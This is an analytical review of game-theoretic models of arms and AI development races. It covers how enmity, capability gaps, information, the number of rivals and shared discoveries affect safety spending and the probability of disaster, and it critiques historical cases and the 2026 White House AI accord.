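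Other results in the paper do not depend on the faulty formula. The proof that risk rises with m under no information is sound. For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a race with no luck is more dangerous than one that is pure luck, and they use simulations for the values in between. Their claim that no information is safer than public information also relies on simulations. In the 2022 draft they state it as a general proposition but support it with graphs for a few values of µ and enmity, and in the published article they claim it only for much of the range.

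### When the loser's carelessness also counts

In the 2013 model, a losing team does no damage, however careless it has been. But real programmes usually run dangerous tests during development, so a developer that eventually loses may already have caused an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American satellite programme, which had a failed launch in December 1957 and succeeded two months later.

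They represent this by making the overall safety level a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. Only the winner's level counts when γ = 1, as in the 2013 model, and the two count equally when γ = 0.5.

The result is clearest with no information, where the equilibrium safety level is the earlier one multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ). When µ is 1.44, enmity is 0.9 and there is no luck, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner counts. If both count equally, each chooses 0.44, so the probability of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

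Sharing responsibility for safety gives each state less reason to be careful. A state's precautions always slow it down, but now they only partly determine whether its own victory is safe. If it loses, they make its rival's victory safer, which a state with high enmity values little. If enmity were 0, the multiplier would be 1 and nothing would change. Economists see the same problem in pollution control, where each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone.

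A second effect appears when the states know their own capabilities. The loser is usually the weaker state and has usually taken fewer precautions, so counting its choices lowers the average level of safety. Weak states become somewhat more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this does not make up for the stronger states becoming less careful. At an enmity of 1 and with no luck, a state with private information chooses a safety level of half its capability if only the winner counts, and a third if both count equally. Their simulations for public information also show risk rising steadily as the loser's share grows from nothing to a half.

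If only the winner can cause a disaster, the main worry is that a reckless developer wins. But if any developer can cause one, even the likely winner has a reason to take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving capable developers more encouragement to be careful, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with them.

### Do historical races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases. Their table ranks the risk the laggard took according to whether the capability gap was small or large and whether it was public.

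| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The American and Soviet race to build long-range missiles: high risk |
| **Public information** | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The researchers chose one case for each combination, already knowing how it turned out, and did not measure the gap, the decisiveness or the precautions in any case. The table illustrates how the model might apply to real events, but it cannot test whether the model is right.

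The model does not always produce the table's ranking either. In the limit where luck plays no part, a laggard far behind a known leader chooses a safety level of 1 − e, while a laggard that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + e). The distant laggard is therefore more careful under public information only if x is less than 1 − e². That includes any laggard with a capability below 0.75 when enmity is 0.5, but only those below 0.19 when enmity is 0.9. When enmity is high, public information about a large gap makes the race safer mainly because the leader can choose more safety, and the laggard may be no more careful than it would be under private information.

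In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a state taking more risks because it believed it was weak.

US information about Soviet missiles was certainly poor. According to papers in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the agency did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and the Soviets tried to keep it from finding out. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that President Kennedy later received intelligence estimates that the gap was a myth. A US estimate published by the State Department put the first generation of Soviet missiles at only four launchers.

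The timing fits the explanation less well. By the article's own figures, the United States had 40 missiles when it discovered its mistake in 1961, and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after American leaders knew they were ahead. The choice in the model is also whether to build with fewer precautions, which is different from building more missiles.

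In an August 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead. In the published article, the researchers wrote instead that the leaders were bluffing in the hope that the United States would give up, but they left the case in the same place in the table. The model also doesn't cover bluffing, because it lets states choose how careful to be but not what to claim about themselves.

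The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States followed in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Sputnik surprised American policymakers, revealed a small gap between the two countries, and pushed President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite project he had treated as a low priority. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, doubted that the government had been surprised, according to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. He recalled Eisenhower saying that he had worried about such a launch for three years or more, and said the satellite mattered to Eisenhower for what it showed about Soviet missiles. If Eisenhower already expected the launch, new information about the satellite race does not fully explain why he changed course. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than other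 technology races.

South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with preventing a race. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s *South Africa Nuclear Overview* describes six gun-type bombs, a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates their yield at 10 to 18 kilotons. Emery-Xu and colleagues' article mistakenly calls the first bomb "thermonuclear", meaning a hydrogen bomb.

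South Africa does not seem to have been close behind any leader. Both superpowers were decades ahead of it, and its neighbours had no comparable programme. Its programme was not fully secret either. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* records a test planned in the Kalahari desert for August 1977, and foreign governments found out about the preparations and protested. The United States also stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa because it suspected a weapons programme. With no close rival, South Africa could have avoided a race whether or not it kept its programme secret.

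Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the wide and well-known gap between those countries and the nuclear powers, which makes a race futile. But the treaty also offers peaceful nuclear technology in return, subjects its members to inspections, and carries the threat of international retaliation. Any of these could keep a country from racing even if the gap were small. The researchers attribute North Korea's decision to race to its high enmity. Without a separate measure of enmity, the model can explain both a laggard that races and one that does not, so neither outcome is evidence against it.

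In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, every state divides a fixed budget between speed and safety and cannot choose to stay out of the race. They say that a model in which states choose how much to spend might explain why most have never started a nuclear weapons programme.

They also use the atomic bomb to illustrate rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their fission results. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it began to spend heavily and accept more risk. Greater certainty about how to build a bomb may well have encouraged this. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which made a German bomb far more threatening. In the model's terms, enmity and decisiveness rose together,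 and we cannot separate their effects from a single case.

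## When does a developer that is behind take the greater risks?

In the 2013 model, where the leader's safety level is Δ/e, a wider capability gap never makes the race more dangerous. A careless laggard does no harm because it never wins, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues model a laggard that can win from behind and can cause a disaster even if it loses. In their model, a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a close one if enmity is high and the laggard's technology works well enough.

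They set out the model in a draft of November 2022, marked preliminary, which Fudenberg and Koh still cited in September 2026.

### Deploying now or waiting

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and each can see the other's level. In every period, both states choose whether to wait or deploy. At the end of the period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a laggard can catch up through luck. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it to win without any danger, which gives states below that level a reason to wait.

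A state at level 1 can deploy only a basic version. A state at level 2 can deploy a strong version, or use its better understanding to build a safer version that is no more powerful than the basic one. A deployment can bring victory, cause a disaster or do neither, in which case the race continues. If both states try to deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally strong. The other state gets its turn only if the first deployment brings neither victory nor disaster.

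Stafford and colleagues give a Cold War example of this trade-off. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made an invasion easier to stop, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war.

Four quantities drive the results:

- *Full implementation risk* is the chance that an attempt causes a disaster when a state deploys the most powerful version it can build.
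- *Partial implementation risk* is the smaller chance when a state at level 2 holds back and deploys the basic version.
- *Low-tech performance* is the chance that an attempt with the basic version ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster.
- *Enmity* (e) means what it did in the 2013 model. Victory is worth 0, losing to a safe winner −e and a disaster −1, which is the old scale with 1 subtracted throughout.

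In their main illustration, the researchers set full implementation risk at 0.11 and partial implementation risk at 0.01. The strong version comes to nothing 75 per cent of the time, and a state has a 0.01 chance per period of learning enough to move up a level. The model's other assumptions then confine low-tech performance to between 0.11 and 0.15. At 0.13, a single attempt has these chances:

| Who deploys what | Victory | Disaster | Nothing |
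|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 state, basic version | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Level 2 state, basic version | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Level 2 state, strong version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The extra knowledge does not make the basic version any likelier to end the race, but it turns most of the disasters into victories.

### Why the laggard gambles

Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the laggard is sure that it will lose if it does nothing. Losing is worth −e. If it deploys, it has a small chance of winning, which gains it e, and a chance of causing a disaster, which costs it a further 1 − e. Write L for low-tech performance and δ₀ for full implementation risk. The chance of winning is then L − δ₀, and the average gain from deploying is

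e(L − δ₀) − (1 − e)δ₀ = eL − δ₀

The laggard deploys when enmity times low-tech performance (eL) is greater than the risk of disaster (δ₀). With an enmity of 0.9, eL is 0.117 and δ₀ is 0.11, so the laggard deploys even though it is more than five times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. It does so because a disaster is only slightly worse for it than defeat.

When two states are both at level 2, each wins half the time if both wait, so an outright victory gains a state only e/2. Deploying the basic version carries a disaster risk of δ₁, the partial implementation risk, so a state is better off deploying it if eL/2 > δ₁, or eL > 2δ₁.

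These two comparisons are behind the paper's Proposition 2. It assumes that partial implementation risk is low, that full implementation risk is moderate and that progress is either slow enough or fast enough. It compares the probability that the race will eventually end in disaster from a gap (levels 2 and 1) and from a tie (both at level 2). There is a threshold, τ, such that:

- if eL is above τ, the gap is riskier than the tie
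- if eL is between 2δ₁ and τ, the tie is riskier than the gap
- if eL is 2δ₁ or less, neither carries any risk, because both states wait for mastery

With the numbers above, 2δ₁ is 0.02. Solving the model gives a τ of about 0.11, which is close to the full implementation risk, as expected from the laggard's calculation. Low-tech performance cannot exceed 0.15 here, so the laggard gambles only if enmity is above roughly 0.74. The table gives the probability of disaster when low-tech performance is 0.13.

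| Enmity | Enmity × low-tech performance | Starting from a gap | Starting from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.17 | 0.022 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.117 | 43.7% | 7.2% |

In most of the middle range of enmity, a gap between the two states is barely safer than a tie. At an enmity of 0.5, the tie is riskier by only three hundredths of a percentage point. The laggard waits, but the leader deploys the basic version period after period, as two level states would, and the race usually ends with such a deployment. The gap is clearly safer only when enmity is between about 0.15 and 0.18, where the leader waits too.

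In the last row, the laggard's own attempts cause about 40 of the 44 percentage points of risk. Gambling raises its chance of winning from about 3 to 9 per cent and its average payoff from −0.88 to −0.87, while the leader's payoff falls from −0.10 to −0.51. The leader would be slightly better off if the laggard caught up, since each state gets −0.49 when they are level.

These figures, like the proposition, describe the best case, because when a setting has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest probability of disaster. They consider only equilibria in which both states follow the same plan and that plan depends only on the current levels of knowledge.

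### How the leader responds

A leader that expects the laggard to gamble has a new reason to deploy: to win before the laggard causes a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, deploying the basic version in a given period is worth only about 0.003 more to the leader than waiting if the laggard also waits, but about 0.057 more if the laggard gambles. In this example the leader chooses the basic version either way. With other numbers, the laggard's gamble leads the leader to give up its caution and deploy the strong version.

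Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck will not risk getting caught taking a short cut, and a runner far behind gives up. A runner who is behind but could still win by cheating is the most tempted. They suggest Russia's emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons as a possible real case, but they do not estimate enmity or performance for any country. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory game in which players who fell behind also chose unsafe development more often, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

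### Why a wider gap stops protecting everyone

In other models, too, the laggard races while the leader holds back, but the laggard does much less damage. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. In their model, the laggard's recklessness matters only if the laggard wins, and one that is well behind seldom wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower's sprint adds no risk until the follower takes the lead.

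Stafford and colleagues' model assumes that a laggard endangers everyone just by competing. Whether that is realistic depends on the technology. A state that rushes out a badly understood cyberweapon can cause damage even if a rival has a better one, as the theft of American cyberweapons by criminals shows. The assumption fits less well if only the most advanced systems are dangerous, because a laggard's system would then be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

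The result also depends on the tie being fairly safe. Equal developers in the 2013 model end up taking no precautions, but here a state at level 2 cannot keep reducing its safety, because it has only two versions to choose from. In the main illustration, moving from the basic to the strong version raises its chance of victory by two percentage points per attempt and the chance of disaster by ten, so neither state deploys the strong version in a tie. Both would deploy it if it raised the chance of victory by more for the same added risk. This happens in the other illustration, where enmity is 0.3 and the full implementation risk is 18 per cent. The probability of disaster there is about 19 per cent in a tie and 9 per cent with a gap.

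The proposition requires the risk of full implementation to be low enough that a desperate laggard accepts it but high enough that two tied states refuse it. In numerical calculations over a wide range of other values, a tie was also no riskier than a gap when enmity and low-tech performance were high. The exceptions were cases where the strong version performed too poorly or was much riskier than the basic one.

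### How a safer technology can make the race more dangerous

*Risk compensation* means that people take more risks once an activity becomes safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The extra risk usually cancels only part of the benefit, but Stafford and colleagues found that in a technology race it can exceed the benefit, so that a safer technology makes a disaster more likely.

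This can happen without competition. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single laboratory that benefits from safety work done by others. The laboratory chooses a capability, C, and humanity survives with probability exp(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. Survival is worth k + C to the laboratory and a catastrophe is worth 0, so k is the value of life without AI. The laboratory's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI if S is less than k.

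Suppose k is 1. With one unit of safety work, the laboratory builds nothing and survival is certain. With two units, it chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61 per cent. With four units, the chance falls to 47 per cent. With each further unit, the laboratory chooses a higher capability, and the chance of survival keeps falling towards 37 per cent.

That extreme result depends on the laboratory always wanting more capability. The essay uses aeroplanes to show what happens when people do not always want more. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Making them safer therefore caused more accidents at first. Later safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

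A race adds a rival's reaction. Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with an enmity of 0.3, a partial implementation risk of 5 per cent and a low-tech performance of 0.5. The strong version comes to nothing only 5 per cent of the time, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period. They then vary full implementation risk. In the safest equilibrium from a gap, behaviour changes at about 17 per cent and again at about 20 per cent. Solving the model at four values gives:

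| Full implementation risk | Laggard | Leader | Both, if the laggard catches up | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | deploys | strong version | strong version | 11% |
| 16% | deploys | strong version | strong version | 17% |
| 18% | waits | basic version | strong version | 9% |
| 22% | waits | waits | basic version | 4% |

The table, read from the bottom upwards, shows what happens as researchers make the most powerful version safer. Reducing its risk from 22 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the probability of disaster, because states that had held back now deploy. Reducing the risk further lowers that probability, since every state is already deploying the most powerful version it has. But even when the risk falls to 5 per cent, the same as for the basic version, the probability of disaster is slightly above 5 per cent, which is higher than when the risk was 22 per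 cent.

The leader's choices change partly because of what it expects later. At 22 per cent it waits, even though the basic version is no riskier than before, because it knows that both states will be cautious if the laggard catches up. At 18 per cent it expects a dangerous tie, so it tries to win before that happens.

The paper's Proposition 1 proves the same pattern, but only for ties. If low-tech performance is in a middle range and partial implementation risk is low enough, the probability of disaster rises with full implementation risk up to a threshold, then drops to a lower constant level. The claim that the pattern also holds when there is a gap is based on numerical calculations.

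The drops also depend on reporting the safest equilibrium. When full implementation risk is 18 per cent, both states deploying the most powerful version they can is still an equilibrium, because a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. In that equilibrium the probability of disaster is about 19 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the safest one.

Higher enmity raises the thresholds. At an enmity of 0.6 they are about 30 and 34 per cent, and the highest probability of disaster rises from about 18 to 33 per cent. Safety research is then more likely to help, because bitter rivals would deploy a dangerous technology anyway, whereas a small safety improvement is more likely to backfire among moderate rivals.

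Backfiring is much less of a concern in a related model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents through an interactive tool. In that model, competition can erode the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice. The models probably differ partly because they allow different choices. A tiny improvement can make a state jump from a safer version to a much more dangerous one if those are its only two options, but it will usually cause only a small change if the state can adjust its risk gradually.

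In both models, safety work helps most reliably when developers already push performance as far as they can, because they have no caution left to give up.

In 2022, Stafford and colleagues noted that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial safety improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use while substantial risks remained. They suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety work until it greatly reduces the danger, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the commercial example of training AI models with human feedback, which makes them more reliable and so may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

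### Changing the assumptions

Stafford and colleagues test the results in three variations of the model. In one, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Their example is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets, during which accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people in the Second World War. In this variation, a state has no reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's disaster, but both propositions still hold because the reward for winning is enough to produce reckless behaviour.

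In another variation, level 3 no longer brings perfect safety, so waiting is less attractive, and a gap of two levels is possible. The two-level gap is more dangerous than either a one-level gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high. When either is low, it is the safest of the three. A laggard that is far behind gives up only if its old technology has little chance of working. The propositions also hold in the third variation, which has more than two states.

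All three assume that a state's chance of ending the race with an attempt does not depend on how far ahead its rival is. Under this assumption, which the researchers call crucial, a laggard always has some chance and never formally drops out. Patent races, however, often end when the laggard quits, and Stafford and colleagues expect that in such a race developers would cut the most corners around the point where the laggard is about to give up. The model also assumes that research moves at a fixed speed and costs nothing. If keeping up were expensive enough, a state might deploy a dangerous technology to stop paying for the race, though they think this would be rare.

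### Should anyone try to change the gap?

Stafford and colleagues accept that their model suggests two ways for middle powers to reduce the risk from a capable laggard. They could help it catch up, so that it could compete without gambling, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But the paper cautions against using the model as a general guide to policy. Its results support this caution, because helping a laggard catch up reduces the risk only if it was already gambling. If it was waiting, the same help increases the risk or leaves it unchanged, so middle powers would have to know which side of the threshold the two states were on.

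Greater openness can also reduce or increase risk. Stolen or published secrets can help a developer that was taking risks because it was behind to catch up with the leader and become more careful, but they can also make a developer that was too far behind to be dangerous capable of causing harm. A leader that expects to lose its secrets soon also has a reason to take more risks while it is still ahead.

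Stafford and colleagues prefer to use the model to spot dangerous moments and then consider every available response. These responses include institutions that build trust, and rewards or penalties that discourage both states from deploying a particularly risky technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race. Reducing enmity is the only change that affects the probability of disaster in the same direction whatever the gap between the states. In the model, it never raises that probability, though it sometimes leaves it unchanged.

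## Do more rivals or shared discoveries change how much developers spend on safety?

Most of the models so far have only two developers. Adding more developers usually raises the risk of disaster, because each has more rivals to beat and its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Sharing discoveries can lower the risk, but only if it also stops anyone from getting ahead again.

### Adding teams to the 2013 model

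Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 formulas work for any number of teams, n. The table compares the probability of disaster for two teams and five, at an enmity of 0.5 and two values of µ, the maximum capability.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
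| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

With public information, more teams always mean more danger, because the top two tend to be closer together. The gap between them averages µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so it halves when the number of teams goes from two to five. With no information, the same increase cuts each team's chance of winning from a half to a fifth. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful, and risk rises unless µ is so high that every team still takes full precautions.

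The exception is private information, where each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e(n − 1)), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If enmity is 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.5 takes every precaution when it has one rival but only half of them when it has four. It takes fewer because it must beat all four, so a slightly higher score raises its chance of winning by a larger proportion.

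However, the winner is now the best of five teams instead of the better of two, so it is seldom weak. When µ is 2, five teams are still riskier than two, since even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only two thirds against four rivals. When µ is 4, five teams are slightly safer. The winner falls short of full safety more often with five teams (24 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent with two), but its average shortfall is a sixth instead of a third. The risk is the same with two teams as with five when µ is about 3.8.

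The improvement at a µ of 4 is less than one percentage point, which is little reason to want more teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Each new team in the 2013 model brings its own capability, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster but delays AGI.

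A single firm that owned all the resources would work faster only to get AGI sooner, while a firm with rivals also improves its chance of beating them. Dividing the industry therefore moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

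The two companies in the earlier example hurried for the same reason when a disaster was worth minus 10. Even winning was worth minus 1.2 on average, but losing to a hurried rival was worse. Both companies would have preferred that nobody build the technology, but neither could prevent it by quitting. A company that could escape the disaster by leaving the race would not have this reason to stay.

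Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than this, because each firm can invest more in precautions as well as speed, but they make AGI more dangerous when there are more. Limiting access to computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

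How a new competitor affects the race depends partly on how cautious it is. The researchers find that a government project that put safety first could reduce risk by encouraging private firms to be more careful, though this improves welfare only in some environments.

### How much of the race comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies how much faster rival labs go than they would under a common rule. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

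Going slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. A disaster at any of the three labs destroys the future value of all of them.

Gan's central quantity is the *value of a month*, V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard, H, is the danger summed over the whole period, and the probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−H). At the speeds Gan compares, V falls as the labs slow down, so each further month of delay reduces the hazard by less.

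A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits has only one cost of delay to consider. A later payoff is worth less, by an assumed 0.25 per cent a month. The rule therefore slows all the labs until V falls to 0.25 per cent. A lab choosing for itself faces a different calculation:

- Its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so if it alone waits a month, the hazard falls by only V/3.
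- Waiting costs it the same 0.25 per cent, plus another 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize of commercial leadership.

It waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, which means that V must be at least 8.25 per cent. That is 33 times the common rule's requirement. For N labs, the requirement is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value.

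Gan separates the two causes by removing one at a time. In one version of the model, speed does not affect who wins the prize. In another, each lab counts all the hazard from its own research instead of a third.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all its own hazard | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
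| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of disaster by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize lowers it by 63 points, or 91 per cent of the total, if done first. If the labs already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest lowers it by only 27 points, or 39 per cent of the total. Each cause multiplies the other's effect, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates in effect gives three times as much weight to every reason for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference and the shared hazard for the other 35 per cent.

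### Which of these numbers are assumptions?

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they reflect the group's judgments about a scenario. Gan also assumed that there are three labs, that the prize makes up half of their total value, and that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. Gan then set κ, the strength of the contest, so that this last assumption holds in equilibrium. At that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The calculation therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to make labs race this hard. It is not evidence that real labs are racing this hard or that a prize is the reason.

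If the racing labs' probability of disaster is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average share of the difference due to the contest falls from 65 to 44 per cent. If that probability is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the shared hazard alone would push labs past the assumed speed, so no prize is needed in the model. No value of κ fits if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

The 69-month figure also depends on how fast computing power grows. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months however slowly the labs go, which makes it nearly 3,000 times larger by the end of the slow path. Labs that devote 0.06 per cent of their computing power to capability can therefore still finish within six years. Under a common rule that allowed a delay of at most 12 months, labs would devote 7.7 per cent to capability, and the probability of disaster would be 47 per cent.

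With the same κ, two labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability, and the probability of disaster is 53 per cent. Four or five labs spend 95 per cent on capability, and the probability rises to 81 per cent. They spend the other 5 per cent on safety, which leaves no computing power for customers. This is possible only because the labs in Gan's model earn no revenue from customers during the race.

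These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself increase the industry's hazard. If each new lab brings its own hazard, the incentive to race peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five that Gan tested.

### What would a voluntary pledge achieve?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond less. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. Rivals barely respond to a small cut by one lab, and they would respond by speeding up if the prize were worth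 less relative to the rest of a lab's business.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

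1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". It leaves legislation for later, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

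Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. The accord could make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety research, but they would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If every lab spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of disaster would fall to about 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

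Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumption that audits can only increase the amount of safety research or make it more productive. A real audit might find a fault that takes months to fix, and the signatories agreed that companies should fix the faults they find. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. The conclusion would hold if companies could fix faults without slowing down, but if audits regularly delayed new models at every company, they would act a little like a common rule on speed.

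### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that the race also disappears if every lab publishes each capability finding as soon as it makes it. All the labs then always have the same technology, so going faster does not improve any lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publication also changes how each lab weighs the hazard. When findings are private, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. When findings are shared, the same research is spread over all three labs' progress, so it brings their common arrival date forward by only a third as much, while the lab still counts a third of the hazard. Its trade-off then matches the industry's, so it chooses the speed the common rule would set, even without the rule.

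This seems to conflict with the 2013 model, in which two equally capable developers take no precautions. The results differ because a developer that is level with its rival can still pull ahead by cutting safety in the 2013 model, but not in Gan's model, where safety spending is fixed and any progress a lab makes reaches its rivals immediately. A single release of secrets that brought rivals level and then left them free to race would be closer to the 2013 case.

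Real publication is also slower and less complete than in Gan's model. Under Gan's contest formula, a lab that kept a discovery private for three months would raise its odds against a rival by about 25 per cent, so some of the racing would return. Labs could also do some of their research in secret. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, could read the published findings.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

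Even developers with identical technology can release it at different times. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or wait one period. The system may be unsafe, and deploying it reveals whether it is. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a limited trial that gives an imperfect indication of safety. It can also watch what happens to its rival, and it learns more from this when the two technologies are more alike.

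An example shows why firms might rush. Suppose that two firms' systems are both safe with probability 0.7 and otherwise both unsafe. A safe system earns a firm 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it 3 before it withdraws the system. Deploying now therefore loses 0.2 on average in the first period. Also suppose that beta tests are perfect, and that a firm that deploys a period before its rival gets three quarters of the market in the second period, earning 1.5 while its rival earns 0.5.

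| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Firm deploys now** | 0.85 | 0.50 |

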